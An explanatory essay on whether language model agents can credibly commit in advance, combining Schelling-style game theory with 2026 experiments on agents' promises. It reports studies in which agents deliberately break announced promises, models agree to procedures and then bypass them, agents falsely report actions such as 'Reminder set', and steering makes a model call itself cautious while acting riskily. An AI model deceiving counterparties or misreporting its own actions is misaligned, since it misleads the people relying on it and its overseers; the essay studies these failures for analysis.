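# Can a language model agent credibly commit in advance to how it will behave?

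## What a credible commitment requires

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act as well as write. People and firms use such agents to buy services, send documents, book travel and make payments. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When agents with different principals deal with each other, one side often has to act before it knows what the other will do, so it wants some assurance first. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how people and states give such assurance. More recently, computer scientists have tried to build software agents that can give it too, with methods that range from fixed rules on what an agent may do to machine-checkable mathematical proofs.

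Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a batch of parts by Friday, and a supplier's delivery agent offers to bring them on Thursday. If the purchasing agent relies on the offer, it will cancel a more expensive backup order, and the production line will stop if the truck never comes. But someone else may offer the supplier more for the truck on Wednesday night. The purchasing agent is the counterparty, the party that must decide whether to rely on the other's commitment, and it cannot inspect the supplier's system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a client who hires another company's agent to do their shopping. The agent may favour its provider's products, and the client may have no way to inspect how it chooses.

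### Commitment, intention, prediction and talk

The standard account of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In it, a player gives up some of his own later options, and the other player chooses differently because he knows this. Schelling gives the example of a driver who goes too fast to stop, so that the other car has to give way. In a better-known version, two cars race towards each other and one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, so he can no longer swerve and the other driver can see that he can't. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between future AI systems, uses this version to illustrate a commitment mechanism.

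Money, like speed, can make a commitment credible. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" won't convince the seller, who knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. This makes $16,000 his actual limit, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

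A commitment is a restriction that an agent places in advance on its own behaviour. It is credible when the counterparty has good reason to expect the agent to keep it even when the agent would gain by breaking it. Schelling lists three ways to bind oneself: remove the option of backing out, hand the decision irrevocably to someone who will want to carry it through, or attach a penalty to backing out. A commitment device is anything outside the agent's later choice that removes an option or changes what the agent would gain or lose by taking it.

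A commitment is more than an intention, since the delivery agent may sincerely plan to come on Thursday and then change its plan when the better offer arrives. It also differs from a prediction. The purchasing agent might forecast from past orders that the supplier delivers 95 times in 100, but the forecast restricts nobody, and it may fail on the night when the rival offer is unusually large. Nor is a commitment the same as cheap talk, an announcement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Talk may still influence what happens, and experiments have begun to measure how often language model agents do what they announced. But Schelling held that talk cannot replace moves, because a move provides evidence that words do not, by visibly sacrificing or risking something or by narrowing the player's later choices.

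### Three conditions

For the purchasing agent to have good reason to rely on the Thursday delivery, three things must hold:

1. the promised act is possible;
2. something binds the delivery agent to it;
3. the purchasing agent can see that binding.

An agent must be able to do what it promises, and this requirement is often not trivial. A delivery agent without permission to dispatch a truck cannot commit to a delivery, however strictly its owners control it. The promise also needs terms that somebody can check. Schelling pointed out that the parties to a bargain often cannot observe the thing they care about and have to base the deal on something related that they can observe. For example, a man who buys votes in a secret ballot pays only if his candidate wins. Similarly, promising a scan at the warehouse gate before five o'clock on Thursday is better than promising "prompt delivery" because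 the scan is easier to check.

A commitment can fail to bind even when both sides want it to. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Companies can solve this problem through the right to be sued, which lets them make promises that others will accept. Someone may also undo a commitment that does bind. The seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. The problem is worse with software, because a supplier that wrote a restriction into its own agent can usually delete it.

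A commitment must also be visible to those it is meant to influence. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, and plans to announce it a few days after switching it on. The commitment is fully binding, but it deters nobody because no other country knows about it.

### When relying pays

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, includes a small trust game that fits the purchasing agent's case and can show how sure the agent must be. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

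| | Supplier keeps the promise | Supplier breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer relies | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Buyer does not rely | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Let *p* be the chance that the supplier keeps its promise. On average, the buyer gets 10*p* by relying on the promise and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* by not relying on it. Relying is at least as good when 10*p* ≥ 4 + 2*p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2.

The threshold of one half depends on the stakes. Here the buyer gains 4 by relying on a supplier that delivers (10 instead of 6) and loses 4 by relying on one that does not (0 instead of 4). In general, with a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*). If a failed delivery stopped the buyer's production line and made the payoff −32 instead of 0, the loss would be 36 and the buyer would need a *p* of at least 0.9. Evidence that justifies relying on an agent in one deal can therefore be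 far too weak in another where the loss is larger relative to the gain.

The buyer can work out *p* from the supplier's payoffs. If the buyer relies on the promise, the supplier gets 20 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If the buyer does not rely on it, the supplier gets 4 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. The supplier therefore does better by breaking the promise in both cases. A buyer who sees this sets *p* at zero and does not rely on the promise, so both end up with 4. Each would have had 10 if the buyer had relied on the promise and the supplier had kept it.

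A penalty can fix this if it exceeds the 10 that the supplier gains by breaking a promise the buyer relied on. Schelling noted that enforcement needs both an authority able to punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Weaker detection requires a larger penalty. If a court or a platform detects only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter a supplier that cares only about its average payoff.

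### How clearly the counterparty must see

Textbook models of commitment assume that one player moves first and that the other observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995) relaxed the second assumption in *Commitment and observability in games* and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. This finding holds for pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which no player chooses at random and none would gain by switching strategy alone.

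The trust game shows why. Suppose the supplier sets its agent in advance to keep or break the promise, and the buyer gets a reading of that setting that is right 99 times in 100. If there were an equilibrium in which the supplier always chose "keep" and the buyer relied, the buyer would be sure of the supplier's choice and would treat any reading of "break" as an error. The supplier could then switch to "break" and collect 20, because the buyer would still rely, so no such equilibrium exists. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is the one the players would reach without the reading, where each gets 4.

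*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that commitment can survive small inspection errors, which matters because every real inspection makes some. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, and it lies close to the noise-free outcome when the noise is small. In this equilibrium of the trust game, the supplier chooses "keep" 99 per cent of the time. The buyer relies after a reading of "keep". A reading of "break" is as likely to be a false alarm as a true one, so the buyer is indifferent and relies in about 37 per cent of such cases. The supplier therefore earns about 9.95 from either setting and has no reason to change. The buyer averages about 9.9, so commitment keeps almost all of its value.

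However, the same game has another mixed equilibrium, in which the supplier chooses "keep" only 1 per cent of the time and both sides earn about 4. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection to explain why the players would settle on the good equilibrium instead. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in games with many players, except for special payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the noise-free game survives small noise, though it need not be the one a given player hoped for.

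Laboratory evidence supports the optimists' view. In an experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support his result.

The cost of observation raises a similar problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that when the second mover must pay even a little to observe the first, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if observation were impossible. The intuition is close to Bagwell's. A buyer already sure of what it will see won't pay to look, and a supplier that nobody watches has no reason to keep its commitment. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value when players are somewhat less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision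 of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied a contest in which the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal, and found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. The theory therefore doesn't require perfect observation. It suggests that a purchasing agent should want checks cheap enough to run every time, and that it should react to a bad reading at least some of the time, because a supplier has nothing to lose if the agent explains every bad reading away.

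### What there is to bind in an agent

A human driver has one steering wheel. An agent's next action depends on several things at once, and somebody can change most of them separately. Write the action as

*a* = *h*(*f*(*w*, *i*, *m*, *x*, *s*)),

where *f* is the model's computation, *w* its weights, *i* its instructions, *m* its memory, *x* whatever it has just read and *s* the random draw that picks its words. The outer function *h* is the host software together with the tools, which turn the model's text into deeds. Holding one of these fixed settles the action only if the others make no difference, and they nearly always do.

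- The weights are the numbers that training has stored in the model. They hold its learned policy, the mapping from inputs to actions. The same weights will honour an order under one set of instructions and cancel it under another.
- The instructions are the text that the principal places in front of the model. The supplier can rewrite them on Wednesday night, and the model may disregard them even if it does not.
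- Sampling is the procedure that draws the next piece of text from the model's probabilities. Fixing it helps to make a run repeatable for a known input, but the counterparty does not know tomorrow's input.
- Memory holds notes and records from earlier steps. A false entry saying that the customer has cancelled is enough to stop a delivery.
- Tools are the functions through which the agent pays, books or sends messages. If the supplier removes the "cancel" function, the agent may still be able to email the driver and tell him to stay at home.
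- The host software runs the loop, passes text to the model and carries out tool calls. Whoever operates it can swap any of the other parts, or start a second agent with none of the restrictions.

Schelling thought that a bargaining agent could be a good commitment device because a principal can give it instructions that are hard or impossible to change and let the other side see this. A language model agent resembles such a messenger, except that its instructions do not by themselves limit what it can do. A clerk with orders to pay $16,000 and no authority beyond that cannot bind the firm to more, whereas a model with the same sentence in its instructions still has whatever access its tools give it. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that text cannot force an agent to comply, that training only makes compliance more likely, and that a malicious email or web page can redirect an agent even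 when its owner is honest.

Inspecting a model's internals is not enough to make its commitments credible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that early writing on AI often imagined elegantly designed systems that could read one another's source code, whereas systems built with present methods may remain as opaque to each other as human brains are. The essay adds that even a fully legible agent could have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection. Similarly, a buyer with a copy of a supplier's weights can test them but does not know whether the supplier's data centre is running those same weights. Some engineers therefore use remote attestation, a signed report from hardware stating which software a distant machine has loaded.

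### When both sides must commit

In the trust game only the supplier needs to bind itself. Many dealings between agents are symmetrical, and the usual model for them is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

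If the other player cooperates, a player scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, the scores are 1 and 0. Defection is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. The order of the scores matters more than their exact values; Tewolde and colleagues use 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same game. The six models they tested always defected in one-shot games of this kind, so the dilemma applies to language model agents too.

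A player here needs to make a conditional commitment, to cooperate if the other player does and to defect otherwise. The other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. If a player visibly commits to cooperate unconditionally, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it defects and leaves the committed player with 0. Schelling showed for a game with the same structure that when the players move in turn, it is enough for the second mover to be able to make the conditional commitment. When they move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. Neither can wait to see what the other does, so each has to condition on something visible beforehand. One candidate is the other player's program, which is the starting point for the theory of program equilibrium.

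## Whether language model agents keep the promises they make

The simplest thing an agent can base its behaviour on is what another agent says it will do. The purchasing agent asks whether the parts will come on Thursday, and the delivery agent says yes. This answer is cheap talk, meaning a costless message. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises the standard theory, in which such messages can inform the listener when the two sides' interests are close enough, but can also be uninformative. How reliably language model agents do what they say is therefore an empirical question, and several groups measured it in 2026.

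### Ten rounds of announcements

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had a group of five agents play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan of what it intends to do and what it will say. The agents then announce their actions in turn, each having seen the earlier announcements. After reading all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its real action. At the end of the round, all the agents see what each one announced and did. Each agent then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, and is shown the scores it gave when it plans the next round.

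The models were GPT-5.2, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In 18 of the 126 conditions, all five agents ran on the same model, and the other 108 mixed two models. Each condition had 20 trials, for a total of about 126,000 decisions. For the single-model groups, the table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke and, in parentheses, the percentage of those breaches that were already in the agent's private plan.

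| Game | How it works | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally; each orders a cheap or an expensive dish | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
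| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must bear a cost or everyone loses | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods | A shared pool grows by half and pays out equally | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort in the group sets the reward | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

How often a model keeps its promises varies from game to game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in one game and 15.3 per cent in another, and Claude-Opus-4.6's rate of broken announcements ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent. A buyer who has seen a model keep nine out of ten promises in one kind of deal therefore has little basis for estimating *p*, the chance that it keeps its promise, in a different kind.

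The payoffs account for part of the spread. In the Diner's Dilemma, switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays a fifth, or 1.2. The diner therefore gains 3.8 whatever the others order, although each diner ends up with 3 if all five order the cheap dish and only 2 if all five order the expensive one. A diner who promises to order the cheap dish gains by breaking the promise, and the GPT-5.2 agents did so almost every time. In Weakest Link, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If all five promise an effort of 5 and keep to it, each earns 5, and a player who drops to 4 earns 4. Claude's perfect record comes from this game, where its agents earned 5 in every round. None of them could have gained by breaking its word, so the record doesn't show whether they would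 keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them.

The rate at which agents broke their announcements changed with experience, though often because they changed what they said more than what they did. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. Their payoff stayed at almost exactly 2 throughout, so they kept ordering the expensive dish but began to announce it. Similarly, GPT-5.2's breaches in Public Goods fell from 97 to 5 per cent while its payoff settled near 5, the amount players get when nobody contributes.

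Claude's record in Public Goods is more encouraging. Its breaches fell from 100 to 8 per cent and its payoff rose to 6.07, which implies that each agent contributed about two of its five tokens on average. An agent gives up 1 for each token it contributes and gets back 0.3, so these agents were mostly keeping promises that lowered their own payoff in that round. However, the other players would remember whether they kept them. Other combinations of model and game showed no such improvement. Llama broke between 83 and 91 per cent of its announcements in every round of Public Goods, and GPT-5.2's breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10 per cent to about a third.

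The study's private plans are text that the model generates, and they may not reflect the computation that produces its actions. A breach that appears in a plan is therefore premeditated only in the sense that the model wrote it down first. The prompts may also have encouraged such breaches. The agent receives an instruction to maximise its own outcome, states separately what it will do and what it will say, and sees its plan again before it acts.

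A broken announcement can also leave everyone better off. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements and earned 2.99 each, almost the cooperative maximum, while GPT-5.2 agents broke about as many and earned 2. Llama's announcements were still informative, because anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted the order by reversing them. The break rate measures how often agents depart from their announcements, but a counterparty also needs to know whether they will act more or less cooperatively than they announced.

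### When the other side reads promises differently

In mixed groups, agents could interpret the same announcement differently. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements of "cheap" as commitments and ordered cheaply in response, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding. When Llama spoke last, after hearing everyone else, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

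The result reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53, so naive trust can't be the whole explanation. Which side loses depends on the game and the make-up of the group. *When Agents Lie* recommends testing the actual combination of models before deploying it, although a test can cover only some of the situations the agents will meet.

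### Promises assigned to the model

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the same six games, each played once. Here the researchers told each model in the prompt what it and the others had publicly announced, instead of letting it write its own announcement, and then asked for its real action. They tested every possible combination of announcements for groups of three to five players.

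On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B, a small open model, to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models committed a breach 72.9 per cent of the time when it could help the agent without hurting the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it could help the agent only by hurting the group.

The 56.6 per cent is a poor forecast of how often an agent would break promises it chose itself, because it comes from going through every combination, including promises that no sensible player would make. One example is promising full effort in Weakest Link when everyone else has promised none. Keeping that promise would reduce the agent's payoff by 10 and help nobody. The paper argues that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own too. But an agent that writes its own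 announcement can choose one it is willing to keep, as Claude did in Weakest Link.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether models knowingly break their promises. In the one-shot study, another model graded the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches, and most of it showed little or no recognition that a promise was being broken. In the repeated games, most breaches already appeared in the model's plan. The prompts could explain this difference, since the repeated games asked for a full plan, including the public message, while the one-shot study asked for an action with brief reasons. Either way, a monitor that looks for an expressed intention to deceive would miss many broken promises.

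### The instructions behind the promise

An agent's prompt can strongly affect whether it keeps its promises, and a counterparty sees only the agent's messages, not the prompt. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with free messages between rounds. The software flipped an agent's action one time in ten, so a defection might be an accident. Each agent's prompt also included a persona that its partner could not see. Agents with a neutral persona broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while agents prompted to mislead broke 84 per cent.

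A classifier trained on the wording of the agents' private reasoning could not tell sincere promises from false ones better than chance. A second classifier, trained on the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer), separated them perfectly, though one of the two groups contained only 25 cases. A supplier would also rarely show a customer the activations.

The institutions around agents also affect their honesty. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six model families by having groups of five agents contribute tokens to a shared pool. Most models rarely broke an explicit promise, but Qwen Plus broke 13.3 per cent of its promises. These rates are far below those in *When Agents Lie*, perhaps partly because this study did not count small shortfalls as breaches. When a manager gained the power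 to punish, Grok 3 went from contributing in 16 per cent of rounds to contributing in all of them. Qwen went from none to between 56 and 76 per cent, but kept misstating what it would give. Most models made false statements more often when the punishment was anonymous. Penalties can therefore change an agent's conduct without making its statements more reliable, which is one reason to consider contracts as a remedy.

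Even so, exchanging messages can make agents steadier, and so easier to plan around, even when nothing binds them. Lorè and colleagues had four small open models play repeated two-player games with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Average payoffs were also higher with messages. However, the experiment did not measure whether agents did what they had said, and messages made play less steady in 5 of the 96 comparisons.

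Agents also make promises to the people who run them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to follow a set procedure, and under the default wording none of them did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and bypassed it each time. Removing the tools that let models delegate the work raised compliance from 0 to 75 per cent.

Newer models do better on a related test. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to ignore it. The agents then faced such a conflict in one of 12 regulated fields, followed by a message challenging their decision. All three models stated the strongest commitment to policy, and they broke it in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. The researchers also swapped the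 model behind an agent while keeping its instructions and memory the same. Some swaps changed how often the agent complied, though its stated commitment never changed. After a supplier changes models, an agent may therefore make the same promise but be less likely to keep it.

### Promises that were never possible

In all these experiments, the agent could have done what it said. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that fail the first of the three conditions for a credible commitment, because the agent cannot do what it promises. For example, a chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it can't send the reminder because it runs only when the user writes to it.

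Their definition comes from earlier work on software agents. A commitment is a tuple

*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩,

in which a debtor *x* owes a creditor *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds, within the time window *δ*, unless *ρ* releases the debtor. For the delivery, *x* is the supplier's agent, *y* the purchasing agent, *α* the delivery, *φ* the loading of the truck, *δ* the time until Thursday at five, and *ρ* a cancellation by the buyer. The commitment is empty if no sequence of steps open to the agent would carry out *α* in time. This can happen in three ways:

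- The agent has no tool for the action. It promises to email a summary but has no access to email.
- The agent will not be running at the right moment and has no means of scheduling anything.
- Someone else would have to act and the agent cannot instruct them, as when it promises that a colleague will call back.

Two other failures leave the user with the same false belief. An agent may have a reminder tool and promise a reminder but never call the tool, or it may report "Reminder set" when it has set nothing. In every case, the reply and a list of the agent's tools are enough to find the fault without waiting until tomorrow.

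The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and things to remember next time. Tang and colleagues tested agents on them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass tickets to human staff.

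With no tools and no information about their own limits, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty promises or falsely reported that they had already acted in 45.9 per cent of replies. Most of these failures were empty promises. Giving the models a scheduler reduced the failure rate to 14.8 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies without tools, mainly because it declined requests or told users how to get the result themselves.

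Both figures have limitations. GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the judge, so it graded its own replies. An automatic checker produced the labels, and human annotators agreed with about 69 per cent of the failures it flagged in their sample. If every disagreement counts in the models' favour, the small models' failure rate is still at least 31.5 per cent. The failure rate also depends on the mix of requests. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and when the models had no tools, these led to failures 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for real voice-assistant commands.

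Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes on the small models. The first adds a few sentences to the prompt about what the agent can do after the conversation ends. The second, a "capability card", also instructs the agent to call the right tool or admit that it can't help. The third runs the checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A refusal is needless if the agent had the tools to do what the user asked, so the setup without tools has no needless refusals.

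| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts works only where the agent has no way to act. The card makes models so cautious that they refuse to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting has the best balance here, though it raised needless refusals by 5 points with the memory tool. It also leaves the tool calls unchanged, so it replaces an empty promise with an honest refusal, but the reminder still isn't set.

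The easiest weakness of a bare promise to repair is that the agent may lack the tools to keep it. Whoever runs the agent knows its tools and can check each promise against them before it goes out. The purchasing agent doesn't have the supplier's tool list, so it would have to trust the supplier's claim that such a check exists. The agent can also still break a feasible promise.

### Who can cancel a promise

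The release *ρ* in the definition also causes a problem. Schelling's house buyer was bound until somebody paid to have the bet called off. An agent's commitment is much weaker than the buyer's if anyone can cancel it for free by sending the agent a message.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether an assistant keeps its promises in a simulated company chat. A team member asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later, someone tells it not to. The researchers adopt a rule from the philosophy of promising that only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator's policy, can release the assistant, so seniority alone is not enough. An assistant can fail by dropping the promise when someone without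 the right to cancel it says to, or by carrying it out after a valid cancellation.

Six models failed in different ways across 1,080 test episodes. With no policy in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69 per cent of runs after the person it had promised cancelled directly. It usually acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never acted after a direct cancellation, but it dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when an uninvolved colleague told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs when such a colleague told it to, and in every run when a manager did. When the person who had been promised the task cancelled it and a bystander then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the bystander in at least two-thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent.

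A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise helped the stronger models. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol handled 81 per cent of episodes correctly, up from 50 per cent. But the policy made gpt-6-luna, another OpenAI model, more likely to carry out promises after a valid cancellation, which it did in 49 per cent of runs instead of 21. Combining the policy with a ledger, in which the agent records its open promises and what has happened to them, raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy from 49 to 83 per cent. An agent therefore needs a reliable record of what it still owes as well as a rule about who may cancel.

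Some agents dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 64 per cent of runs and gpt-6-luna in 36 per cent, although one badly specified task explains part of it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this kind of forgetting directly by giving agents delayed tasks to carry out at the right moment during a simulated week of other activity. The best agent, running on GPT-5.4, reached 65.1 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed tasks and mistaken actions. A delivery agent that intends to come on Thursday may therefore fail to send the truck even if it receives no better offer.

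### Whether a model can predict its own behaviour

Someone who sincerely promises to do something also expects to do it. If a model cannot predict its own behavior, its promises may be sincere in every sense that applies to a model and still give the listener very little evidence of what it will do.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using nine behavioural benchmarks and 12 model configurations. One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user pushes back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates and computed the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.04 when models saw only a description of the situation, 0.19 when they saw their own past results,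 and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

Even that modest score did not reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers asked models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's own behaviour at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35, and other models' measured behaviour reached 0.53. Asking a model about itself also introduced a flattering bias. On benchmarks where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of a generic agent. A buyer who wants to predict how a supplier's agent will behave would do better to look at how similar agents have behaved than to ask the agent itself.

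Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than smaller models (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a small improvement remains possible.

Earlier results were more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes two relevant studies. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. These models predicted those answers better than other models trained on the same behaviour, which suggests some privileged access to their own tendencies. In tests by Laine and colleagues, models predicted their own outputs fairly well but were barely better than chance at saying which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)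 calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

The two sets of results can both be right, because Binder and colleagues asked about the answer to one known prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents such a tendency, so the model cannot find it by introspection. A promise about Thursday looks more like a tendency than an answer to a known prompt, because the delivery agent does not know what messages, offers and instructions it will have received by then.

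An agent's description of itself is also easy to tamper with. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that researchers could steer a model's internal activations so that it described itself as cautious while taking risks. Steering along directions derived from descriptions of character changed what the model said about itself but almost never changed what it did. A supplier with access to the weights could therefore make its agent sound more trustworthy without changing how it behaves.

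Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve four models' predictions of their own behaviour by training each model on a record of that behaviour. The predictions improved for the kind of behaviour in the training data but not for other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new predictions partly described their behaviour before training. A supplier that trained its agent this way would have to measure the agent's behaviour again afterwards, and the buyer could then ask for those measurements instead of the agent's predictions.

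## Programs that read each other's source code

A promise gives the counterparty little to rely on if the agent can still act differently later. At the opposite extreme, a principal fixes everything the agent will do and lets the counterparty read it in advance. Game theorists have studied this ideal case since the 1980s. It shows what agents could achieve if their commitments were perfectly binding and visible, and which problems would remain.

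The usual model is a program game, in which each player of an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, the moves are *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁), and the players receive the original game's payoffs for those moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

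A program that never stops running would leave the game without a result, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a failure to halt as a default move such as defection. Programs also need their own source code, which they can receive as an extra input or reproduce with a known programming trick.

Several people arrived at this idea independently. McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading its opponent's source code. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz (2004) with formalising it. Caspar Oesterheld describes a possible application in an interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), in which charities that let AI systems decide how much to give to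 one another could publish the systems' source code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the programs might even be prompts that language models carry out.

### The copy test

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all used essentially the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit it earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

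In the ordinary game, a player who defects leaves the other's move unchanged and gains 2. Here, a player can defect only by submitting a different text, and the other program reacts to that text. The copy test therefore lets both players commit conditionally, which simultaneous moves normally prevent.

But this equilibrium is fragile. If one player changes a comment or adds a space, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", which is the same rule in a different order. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable programs, but only ones they already know about. Two firms that relied on the copy test would also have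 to install every software update at the same moment.

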